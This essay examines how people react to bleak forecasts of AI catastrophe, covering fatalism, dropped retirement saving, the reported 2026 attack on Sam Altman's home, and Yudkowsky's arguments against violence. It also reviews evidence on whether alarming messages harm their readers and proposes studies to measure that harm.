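Accepting that AI will probably cause a catastrophe does not settle what to do next. Acceptance turns into giving up or recklessness when people draw a wrong conclusion from the bleak forecast. Fatalists conclude that nothing can help, others stop planning for a future they doubt they will see, and a few may decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Someone who decides against another year of alignment work has not necessarily given up, because they may have a better use for the year.

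### "Unlikely" becomes "impossible"

Fatalism can start when people round a 0.5% chance of survival down to zero, then reason as if it really were zero. Yudkowsky's line about going "from 0% to 0%" makes this mistake easy, although he didn't conclude that effort was pointless. Giving up doesn't require this kind of reasoning, since the animals in the helplessness experiments became passive without it.

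People can also become fatalists by treating the failure of one plan as the failure of all of them. In *The AI doomers are getting doomier*, published in The Atlantic, Wong (2025) wrote that pessimists were "tilting closer and closer to a sort of fatalism". He quoted Soares, who said "We've run out of time" to build good enough technical safeguards. But Soares was a pessimist rather than a fatalist, because he had given up on only that route. In October 2026 he said in an interview that "we could absolutely still stop this race", according to TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026).

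One way to tell a pessimist from a fatalist is to ask what would improve the odds. A pessimist can usually name something, such as a treaty, even if they doubt it will happen, while a fatalist dismisses each new proposal without hearing the details.

Warnings may encourage fatalism when they don't mention anything people can do. After Coxon's resignation, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon hadn't answered "the most essential question", what people were supposed to do about it. In the American climate survey, people who thought nothing could help were less willing to act, so it is probably safer to include a plan, though a warning can be true and worth giving without one.

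### The climate movement's argument over collapse

Climate activists had a similar argument years earlier. The American writer Roy Scranton said that "this civilization is already dead" and that people should admit they couldn't save it and start adapting. *Existential therapy for the end of civilisation* (Szumer, 2021) traces this attitude to Scranton's time as a soldier in Iraq. Every morning he imagined being killed, then told himself he was already dead and only had to bring the others back alive.

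Jem Bendell, a British professor of sustainability, took a similar position in his 2018 paper on "Deep Adaptation". He considered near-term social collapse inevitable, and asked readers what they wanted to keep, what they should give up and what older ways of living they could restore. People who act on these questions have plenty to do, but most of it is preparation for collapse.

The climate scientist Michael Mann thought Scranton might be "the ultimate doomist" and warned that doomism may now do more harm than denying climate change. The climate writer Ketan Joshi called doomism "the new denialism". Both worried that people who think it is too late will stop pressing for emissions cuts. Szumer cites polls in which the share of Australians who thought it was too late rose from 15% in 2006 to 28% in 2019. The polls don't show whether writers like Scranton caused the rise, or whether the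 people who thought it was too late had become less active.

Scranton denies being a fatalist and says he doesn't know what will happen. He has also praised people who "fought and bled and died" in American labour and civil rights struggles. Szumer, who found comfort in Scranton's books, concludes that Scranton tells people to live as if they were doomed while admitting they might not be.

Szumer's main objection is that a person's death is final, while a civilisation can be doomed to very different degrees. Warming of 1.5°C and of 4°C would produce very different worlds, and which one we get depends largely on politics. It is therefore too late to prevent some losses but not others. This objection is less useful against pessimists about AI, because extinction has no milder version, but the probability of extinction and the time before it happens can still change.

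Britt Wray, who studies climate anxiety, has met people who see the Earth as a hospice. In *Balancing Hope and Fear*, an extract from her book *Generation Dread* published by One Earth Sangha, she recalls some who were sure that a new grandchild would not live past thirty, or that the whole global system would collapse within ten years. She asks how anyone can know this will happen regardless of what people do now. She reports that scientists disagree over claims that collapse is inevitable, and that several have fiercely attacked those claims. Wray thinks such stories can come true by making people passive. However, she doesn't want people to be cheerful all the time, and cites research suggesting that grief and outrage can increase support for environmental campaigns.

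### Living as if there were no later

Disengagement starts with the thought that the future will probably be short. People then act as if the future didn't count at all, and stop studying, saving or working. Others can find this hard to distinguish from a sensible change of plan.

In August 2025 Forbes reported on a student who had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she said, a remark Landymore repeats in *AGI In the Sky*. She left her degree without giving up on AI risk, since she went to work for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Whether such a choice makes sense depends on the forecast and the alternative. Suppose a student has two years left and sees a 20% chance of dying before graduating. That reduces the expected value of the degree by only a fifth, so this risk justifies leaving only if the student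 can do something else at least 80% as valuable as the degree.

TechSpot reports that Soares has not paid into his 401(k), an American workplace pension, for a decade. He has spent that time trying to prevent the catastrophe he expects. In *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong writer argues that people who think stopping AI may be necessary for survival, and could work, should devote much of their time and money to it. By that standard, someone who stops saving to fund a campaign is still engaged. Seeing fewer friends, leaving letters unopened and no longer saving may together be signs of giving up. They can also be symptoms of depression, which a doctor can treat whatever happens with AI.

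In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong users in November whether they had cut their savings or working hours, or started doing the things they wanted to do before superintelligence arrived. The first two people to reply were against it. One argued that anyone who feared that AI would create a permanent underclass should try to stay out of it rather than save less. The other wrote that even people who put their chance of dying within two years at 80% should have a plan in case they survive.

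A draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, suggests that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. Someone who would normally save 15% of their income, and puts that chance at 20%, would save 3%.

A simple economic model gives nearly the same answer. Suppose that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, whether now or in retirement. The best share of income to save is then

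*s* = *pw* / (1 + *pw*)

where *p* is the chance of needing the money and *w* is how much the person cares about retirement compared with the present. If they would save 15% when *p* is 1, *w* is about 0.18. When *p* falls to 0.2, they should save about 3.4%.

However, the rule assumes that savings are worthless once transformative AI arrives. AI could transform the economy without killing anyone, and people who lost their jobs to it would need their savings more than they do now.

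Some people make smaller changes. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a forum user reports still saving for retirement but spending more freely, throwing more parties and moving into AI work. Another user points out that a Roth account, an American retirement account funded from taxed income, is better than a taxable savings account even for someone certain that the world will end by 2030, because they can withdraw their contributions at any time. Under the post *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a commenter adds that American means tests generally ignore money in retirement accounts. Pessimists who avoid these accounts may therefore lose these advantages without gaining anything.

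The public shows little sign of mass disengagement. *Why Gen Z's wealth-building future could be threatened by AI* (Cameron, 2026) reports a survey in which 40% of Americans, and 51% of Gen Z, saw workplace AI as a threat to their retirement plans. But an executive at U.S. Bank, which had surveyed 5,000 adults, said many younger Americans were changing how they pursued their financial goals rather than abandoning them. Those surveys concern money and jobs, so they can't show how people would react if they expected to die.

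### "We're all dead anyway"

Someone who is sure everyone will die may decide they can't make things worse, so they might as well try anything. This reasoning too depends on rounding a small chance down to zero. Even a 1% chance of human survival is worth 83 million lives in expectation, and a desperate act could destroy it.

In the fourth question of Yudkowsky's 2022 post, an imaginary questioner asks whether to lie to keep people's spirits up, and then whether lying about the odds might win resources for the cause. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lied, nobody could rely on what they said, so they couldn't work together if an unexpected hope appeared.

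Yudkowsky thinks some people shouldn't try to calculate consequences at all. If you ask them whether to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, they count only the money that reaches the poor. Someone suited to such calculations soon also thinks of the insurance costs, the chance of getting caught and what would happen if everyone did it. He advises people who miss these consequences to rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour.

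He then asks why anyone would break their moral rules if doing so wouldn't even save the world. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. He expects every proposed sacrifice of ethics to fail like everything else, and says this makes him a relatively safe person to be around.

A commenter objected that this assumes no unethical plan could work, and argued that people should break moral rules for a plan that improved the odds by as little as one in 100,000. If Yudkowsky's restraint depends on expecting such plans to fail, anyone who expects one to succeed has no reason to show the same restraint. Another user replied that most people misjudge such tiny improvements and often can't tell whether a plan would help or hurt. On this view, thinking you have found an exception is a sign that you are misjudging the plan.

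The reply is strong because drastic acts can do much more harm than the good they are meant to do. Suppose someone believes that an act would raise the chance of survival by one in 100,000. If there is just a 1% chance that it would instead lower that chance by one in 1,000, it does more harm than good on average. Nobody can estimate such numbers well enough to rule that out.

A third person suspected that people who say they care only about outcomes cite side effects as an excuse to keep rules they are uncomfortable breaking. That may be true of some of them. But it is safer to refuse on principle to hurt people, and to treat the argument about side effects as extra support, because the refusal then still holds when a desperate person miscalculates the outcomes.

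### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, which set fire to an outside gate but injured nobody, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Authorities allege that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw it, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. San Francisco's district attorney called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life", according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

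Prosecutors say police found a document on the man that discussed "our impending extinction", advocated killing the heads of AI companies and asked others to join him (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent.

He pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which include attempted murder. His lawyer blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" (Newsday, 2026), and said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). When the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, no court had yet decided what he had done or why.

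So the case isn't a confirmed example of despair driving someone to violence. Even the prosecutors' account doesn't quite fit, because a person who asks others to join him presumably thinks violence could achieve something, whereas the reasoning Yudkowsky criticized in 2022 starts from the belief that almost everything will fail.

### "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction"

Yudkowsky responded to the attack that month in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wrote that violence would not stop superintelligence and that only an international ban enforced by governments could.

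Most of the essay explains why stopping one person or company wouldn't help. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, that company's rivals would buy its chips. If one researcher failed to make a discovery, another would soon make it. A ban in one country wouldn't be enough either, since a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere.

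Yudkowsky contrasts stopping AI research with campaigns where partial success counts. Blocking one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler, but he argues that shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

This is the weakest step, because even a short delay would be valuable, and MIRI wants a long one. His point about replacement is stronger, since it suggests violence wouldn't achieve even a short delay. He also expects violence to make a treaty less likely by reducing public sympathy for the movement. If a treaty had a 5% chance of saving humanity and an attack lowered that to 4.9%, the expected death toll would rise by 8.3 million.

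The essay distinguishes a law's use of force, which people can predict and avoid, from attacks by individuals, which they can't. Yudkowsky's treaty would gather the most powerful AI chips in a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. If a country defied the treaty and diplomacy failed, the members would have to be willing to destroy its datacentre with conventional weapons. Some opponents have called this a disguised incitement to violence. Yudkowsky replies that states must spell out such threats in advance so that nobody has to carry them out. He cites international efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that such a system doesn't require a world dictatorship.

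He also responds to people who think desperation changes whether violence makes sense. He argues that an act's wickedness is no evidence that it works. Killing puppies, for example, would not help a parent whose child has cancer, however certain the diagnosis. When supporters of faster AI development taunt their opponents for not being violent, he takes it as a sign that the supporters expect to benefit from the violence.

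Even people with no stake in the matter often taunt AI researchers for not resorting to violence. The blogger Sean Goedecke reports that after Coxon resigned in September, some people thought AI researchers couldn't really believe in the danger, because anyone who did would be bombing datacentres instead of posting online. People who argue this way treat violence as a test of sincerity and ignore whether it would help.

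One commenter thought the puppies were a poor comparison because a person who attacks an executive probably believes the executive is helping to cause the danger. The commenter wanted an example where the target has some connection to the disease. The comparison does leave out that connection, but Yudkowsky answers the objection in his passage on replacement.

The essay's claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often drew the most argument. A commenter who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Another distrusted the studies because researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works better, and because violent groups that win can hide or justify what they did. Others answered that Yudkowsky was talking mainly about countries with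 functioning police, which excludes most of the revolutions people cite. Even if violence has succeeded more often than the studies suggest, an AI company would still replace a chief executive who was killed.

In 2022, Yudkowsky argued against violence on the grounds that extreme acts would fail because nearly everything would. By 2026, he was arguing that violence could damage a plan he was defending. The newer argument should persuade more people, but not a complete fatalist, who thinks there is nothing left to damage. This is another reason to correct people early when they round a small chance of success down to zero.

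### Do the slogans make any of this more likely?

Nobody has tested whether "dignity" or "playing to your outs" makes these failures more or less common. Talk of dying could encourage fatalism, though Yudkowsky also warned against desperate schemes. Talk of outs could keep people looking for a way to survive, but Ladish's critics feared it would make them rash.

The attack on Altman's home doesn't help settle this question, because the police and court accounts in news reports mention extinction but neither slogan. The accused had joined the online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development and condemned the attack. PauseAI told the Associated Press that he had posted about 34 messages there, none explicitly calling for violence. If the allegations are true, contact with people who had a lawful plan did not prevent the attack.

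Violence is also too rare for anyone to detect a slogan's effect on it. Suppose one reader in a million would turn violent in a given year, and a slogan doubled that rate. Among a million readers, researchers would expect two cases instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In 2022 Yudkowsky had an imaginary questioner ask whether it was wise to speak plainly if this could drive fools to desperation. He answered that he had tried for years not to panic people, that it hadn't worked, and that humanity's chances were better if people could talk openly. In 2026 he added that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to behave, but can't succeed every time because some people are mentally ill. He doesn't estimate how many people plain speech might push towards violence, or how many it might help.

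Disengagement is common enough to study, but people choose the slogan they like, so a survey could find a difference between those who prefer "dignity" and those who prefer "outs" even if neither slogan had changed anyone's behaviour. Someone who already wants to stop working may prefer "dignity", and someone already drawn to a drastic plan may prefer "outs".

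## Did publicly voiced despair harm readers?

Some readers said that Yudkowsky's 2022 post had hurt them. Others complained that it would discourage researchers or make people who worry about AI look unhinged, and a later critic thought the whole community was addicted to dread. These harms can occur separately. For example, a reader may be frightened by the post and start working on alignment, while a researcher may decide the work is pointless without feeling any distress.

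### What readers of the 2022 post said

In one of the more than 500 comments on the post, a reader wrote that it had "literally brought me to tears" and asked for guidance on living with the idea that humanity is doomed. The reader guessed that thinking about doom every day hurts 10 to 40% of AI researchers "pretty badly", but admitted knowing little about their states of mind.

Another reader wrote that seeing the post so strongly upvoted "makes me feel like I'm going crazy". They hadn't enjoyed it, didn't expect it to make them happier or more productive, and asked people to explain their votes. Their distress seems to have come less from fear of dying than from seeing their own community praise something they found useless.

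The post spurred on some of the people who answered. One read it alongside a technical report on alignment, concluded that "we actually have no idea what to do", and set aside four days to see whether they could make any progress. Another decided they couldn't leave the problem to the experts. A third found the thought of dying soon motivating and wondered about giving up a well-paid job to work on preventing catastrophe. But they would probably go into art if the chance of success was literally zero, so it mattered to them whether Yudkowsky's "0%" was rounded.

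The best-known report of lost motivation is second-hand and comes from Ladish, who described a leading alignment researcher's experience in a comment under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. The researcher complained about Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans, so the April post may have played only a small part. Ladish still wanted Yudkowsky to keep looking for flaws in plans, which he thought Yudkowsky did very well.

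A few enthusiastic newcomers may not make up for one discouraged expert. If a leading researcher who works 2,000 hours a year loses a tenth of their effort, that is 200 hours. Seven newcomers would each have to work about four full days to replace them, and they would lack the researcher's skill. But nobody knows how much effort the researcher lost, or whether any of the newcomers kept going.

People can also do more as they become more distressed. A PauseAI organiser described sobbing in the shower when they finally felt that the world was going to end. They then founded a local group in Phoenix and handed out flyers despite severe social anxiety.

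A climate activist who answered the call for guidance thought a movement could manage this kind of distress. Some members of the activist's movement had become too depressed to act, so the movement began to treat mental health as a resource. It asks people which activities give them energy and what would have to change for them to carry on for another decade. The activist reported that this was working and that people didn't need optimism to keep going.

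### Did it damage the cause's reputation?

One commenter's brother refused to look into AI risk because he considered Yudkowsky an alarmist and found the community "culty". The brother's main examples were controversies from years before the 2022 post. Someone else replied that far fewer people would have believed in the problem without Yudkowsky. Both could be right, since a writer can win over a committed minority while putting off many others.

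On the Effective Altruism Forum, Perkins wrote that to people with a low p(doom), "fearmongering on this scale is absolutely insane", and accused Yudkowsky of calling for nuclear strikes. The accusation is wrong, since Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would rely on conventional weapons, but it shows how his message can sound to someone who doesn't share his forecast.

Another critic predicted that the damage would come later, when the first human-level AI arrives and people are still alive. AI developers would then treat Yudkowsky and MIRI as a laughing stock, while there was still time for useful alignment work. Anyone who forecasts near-certain doom without saying when, or what should happen first, runs this risk. MIRI has found a larger audience since 2022, including for a bestselling book, which suggests that the post has done limited damage so far, though it doesn't show how many people a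 gentler message would have reached.

### The case for plain speech

The post's fifth question is whether plain speech might drive fools to desperation. Yudkowsky accepted that people might do unhelpful things after being "driven mad by overhearing sane conversations". He spoke plainly anyway because he thought that no plan remained for a panic to disrupt, and that if humanity survived, it would most likely be partly because people had talked about the danger.

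The first reason depends on Yudkowsky's forecast. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% thinks there are plenty of plans left to disrupt, and the discouraged researcher may have been working on one. The second is stronger, because people who hide their pessimism can't compare forecasts or warn each other that a plan is failing. But it supports giving an honest forecast, not any particular wording. In his answer, Yudkowsky also considered only the harm that panicking people might do to others. He didn't weigh the pain of the reader who cried, who hadn't panicked or done anything foolish.

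Elsewhere in the post, when asked whether to run through the streets wailing, he recommended having a breakdown in private or with a trusted friend, because he thought public wailing would lead others to associate belief in the danger with people who can't control their emotions. So he agreed that people should take care over how they deliver a true forecast, at least when the cause's reputation was at stake.

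Yudkowsky meant the April Fool's ending kindly, and he expected some readers to be happier and more productive if they took the post as a joke. But someone already in distress could hardly rely on that reading when the ending left other readers unsure of his real views.

Bensinger made a more general defence. He thought one of the post's critics wanted stricter norms for sharing a high p(doom) than a low one. He argued that both estimates are claims about the world and deserve the same scrutiny, and that placing a special burden on alarming views would lead people to censor themselves.

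For example, suppose five researchers put p(doom) at 10% and five put it at 50%, for an average of 30%. If a stricter norm silences three of the pessimists, the average estimate people hear falls to about 21%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The critic answered that he objected to Yudkowsky publishing an extreme estimate without explaining his reasons or what had made him gloomier, and that he hadn't asked for a double standard. Asking for an explanation is fair, and the same request applies equally to someone who announces a p(doom) of 0.1%.

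Writers can hold a bleak forecast to the same standard of evidence as any other and still take extra care in delivering it. A doctor needs good evidence for any diagnosis but will take more time to explain a fatal one, and frank talk with dying patients seems to do little harm when it includes what the patient wants. Yudkowsky could have kept his forecast but written "well under 1%" instead of "0%", mentioned that most of his colleagues in the field were less pessimistic, and left out the joke. These changes would have made the post more accurate and easier to bear. They might also have made it less forceful, and a few readers said its bleakness got them to act.

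In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI still called candour a good default and a way to get its ideas taken seriously. Soares has since argued that the speaker's manner matters too, because listeners will treat a belief in the danger as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. His advice is about persuading people and doesn't cover how to help a listener who is already persuaded and can't sleep.

### Dread as a habit

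In 2012 Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills, and he left in 2018. He says he later realised that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In November 2022 he explained on LessWrong how he thought this worked.

Valentine starts with a person who has some inner pain they can't bear to feel. Thinking hard about AI distracts them from it, and there is always more to think about, because the danger is serious and has no quick solution. But the thinking keeps their body in a state of alarm and leaves the pain untouched, so they need more distraction. They also alarm other people, who then do the same. His worst period, in 2015 and 2016, took him close to severe depression and suicide.

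He argued that a racing heart is a mistake when nothing a person does in the next few minutes will affect their survival, but insisted that he wasn't denying the risk from AI. One commenter imagined someone locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days unless they find the code for a five-digit lock. At one code a second, trying all 100,000 takes nearly 28 hours, so it makes sense to hurry even though no particular minute is decisive. Someone else replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help with the codes. That seems right about panic, though a milder sense of urgency could get the person in the room started.

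Valentine advised people to pause when thoughts of AI come up, pay attention to their body for a few seconds, and then carry on. This is close to what Bloom and the ACT therapists recommend. He also made a bolder claim, that people caught in the habit can't do useful work on AI until they break it. A critic replied that people who were still dealing with their fears have probably done almost all the good and important work in history.

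Valentine also wrote that the need to hear what to do about the real AI problem comes from the addiction. This makes his theory very hard to refute, because an objection counts as a symptom. Several readers said his description didn't fit them at all and that they still thought AI was likely to kill everyone.

Other readers recognised themselves in Valentine's post. One wished they had read it in 2018, when they were "spiraling really badly". Another had suffered serious distress that fixed on ideas from the community, but said the community hadn't caused it. A third knew two people with a similar dread of environmental collapse, and thought both had already been anxious and the environment gave them a respectable explanation for their anxiety. If that is common, gloomy writing attracts people who are already distressed as well as upsetting others, and a survey that found its readers unusually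 anxious couldn't show how much of the anxiety the writing had caused. A fourth felt awful and helpless after only skimming the post, so a warning about dread can also upset people.

Anna Salamon, another co-founder of CFAR, had noticed the problem before 2022. Over 12 years she had talked with a few hundred people who were coming to take AI risk seriously, and she thought the change was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some agonised over whether they could still buy a cup of hot cocoa when the money could go to something important. Yudkowsky's tone in 2022 can't have caused this distress, which came from believing that the stakes were enormous.

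### Should people reconsider in 2028?

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, which Valentine posted in June 2025, proposes that people collectively pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 "feels basically like it does today". He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. Investors give the order in advance because they may not think clearly once they are losing money. Valentine suspected that without a date, people would keep feeling that things were getting worse whatever happened.

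He thought the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, with unclear results. In his view, fear helps people escape an immediate danger such as a burning house, but when the danger unfolds over decades, it exhausts them without making them safer. He also blamed fear for deceit and for contempt towards outsiders. He wanted people to describe a future worth aiming for, so that they offered an alternative as well as a warning.

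The first commenter to reply objected to the date. They thought most people with fairly short timelines expected the critical period to fall around 2032 to 2037, and so would learn little from a quiet 2028. Suppose someone is 50% confident in a theory that implies a 20% chance of obvious upheaval by 2028, and expects no upheaval if the theory is false. A quiet 2028 should lower their confidence only to 44%. Another commenter predicted that both sides would then claim to have been right. A third replied that the date could still test the dramatic forecasts that get the most attention, which cluster around 2027 to 2029.

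The condition already looks unlikely to hold, because January 2028 won't feel like June 2025 if AI keeps advancing at its current rate. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, lists an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, among the events that raised the stakes that year. But the better part of Valentine's argument doesn't depend on a date. If constant fear is wearing people out, they have reason to change their habits now, especially if they expect the work to last another ten years.

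### The public argument after Coxon resigned

Until 2026, most people who argued about despair had chosen to read about AI risk. Coxon's resignation brought the subject to people who hadn't. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's seven posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the announcement by Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024.

Coxon's argument was more specific than the alarm it caused. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. The most widely circulated account was simpler,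 as in TechSpot's headline, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026).

People at Anthropic then confirmed the fear without offering much relief. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to paddo, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. A frightened reader could learn from this that the experts were worried too, but not what to do about it, which was Forlini's complaint.

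Some critics thought the danger was invented. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, calls warnings about it a proven way for the industry to build hype and influence regulation, and says they end up "terrorizing the public". After she shared a sceptical thread on Instagram, she got a flood of messages, many from anxious people. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, report that friends, neighbours and relatives were coming to them for reassurance. They offered a reading list and quoted Bender and Hanna's book, which calls the evidence for doom scenarios thin or even nonexistent.

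These writers are a good source on the distress, because worried people came to them, but their explanation is weaker. A company may profit from making its product sound powerful, but Coxon left the industry, and a claim that is useful to a company can still be true. Their reassurance also works only for readers who accept that there is nothing to fear. People who look into the evidence and stay worried need a different kind of help.

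Other critics were more concerned with how the message spread. Lambert writes that people had been "striking matches for years" about AI risk, but the public wasn't receptive. By September 2026 it was, and the views that spread were among the most extreme because, in Lambert's view, fear is the simplest story. On this account, the size of the reaction had more to do with timing than with anything Coxon wrote.

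*Varieties of Doom* criticises the word "doom" for covering many different outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse. People who stop believing in one outcome start worrying about another, which helps explain why arguments rarely calm anyone. Readers can check a warning that names one outcome, such as losing control of a particular kind of system.

The public was also gloomy before Coxon's warning, so some of the people who felt dread in September 2026 would have felt it anyway. The "funeral" remark in the title of Torres (2026), *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, came from a political scientist around 2017. Torres uses "existential mood" for the public mood that arises from shared answers to questions such as whether humanity could die out, and how soon. One such mood followed the discovery in the 1850s of the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the Earth would one day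 become uninhabitable.

### What experiments on alarming messages found

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly messages about health. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 participants. Messages meant to frighten people moved their attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical recipient ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

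That is good news for people who want to sound the alarm, but it provides little evidence about harm, because the researchers counted a message as a success if people moved towards the recommended action, even if it also left them miserable. The messages worked better when they told people they could do something effective, and when the action was needed only once, as with a vaccination. Yudkowsky's 2022 post gave readers few concrete suggestions, and alignment research takes years.

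In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change with 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a text of gloomy facts written to arouse negative emotions. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other approach. But none of the 11 increased how much people did of a tedious number-checking task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it.

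If AI is similar, despair will spread widely but prompt little work, at least among the general public. Coxon's very large audience is consistent with despair spreading widely. Researchers who already do this work professionally may respond differently, and neither study followed them.

The newer experiments on AI measure concern and willingness to act. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. This is evidence against the common charge that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. None of the AI studies, including *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and the experiments by Granulo and colleagues, shows whether an alarming message leaves people anxious or depressed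 weeks later.

### How could anyone measure the harm?

The comments show that the 2022 post upset some readers and energised others, but not how many. People with strong reactions are more likely to comment, and anyone who left the forum in despair probably didn't. A reader who cried may have felt better the next day, or may already have been depressed. News reports have the same weaknesses, and view counts don't help, because X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen. Above all, testimony can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the wording. If the danger is real, learning about it will cause some distress, and critics can fairly blame a writer only for distress beyond that.

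A commenter on Valentine's 2022 post suggested having two groups work on the same research problem, one in "doom mode" and one in "sober mode", to see which made more progress. That would test motivation over a few days. To measure distress as well, researchers could recruit people who had just signed up for an introductory course on AI risk, since they were going to encounter the subject anyway. They would all read the same forecast and arguments, but the researchers would randomly vary whether the tone was despairing or measured and whether the text ended with things the reader could do. Comparing them with another group that started the course later would show the effect of the forecast itself.

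The researchers would record anxiety, sleep, p(doom) and hours spent on AI safety beforehand, the next day, and one and six months later. They would need nearly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two tones. To detect a rare but serious harm, such as the despairing version raising the share of people with severe distress from 2% to 3%, they would need about 3,800 per group.

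To measure damage to reputation, researchers would need a different sample. They would survey people who have never thought about AI risk and ask whether they trust the writer and want to hear more. The culture Valentine describes is the hardest to study, because he thinks people build it by alarming one another over years. Researchers could assign whole course groups to different styles of discussion and follow the members after the course ends. They should decide in advance what counts as harm, because a participant who sleeps badly for a week and then does six months of useful work that they are glad to be doing would seem harmed in the first survey but doing well in the last.
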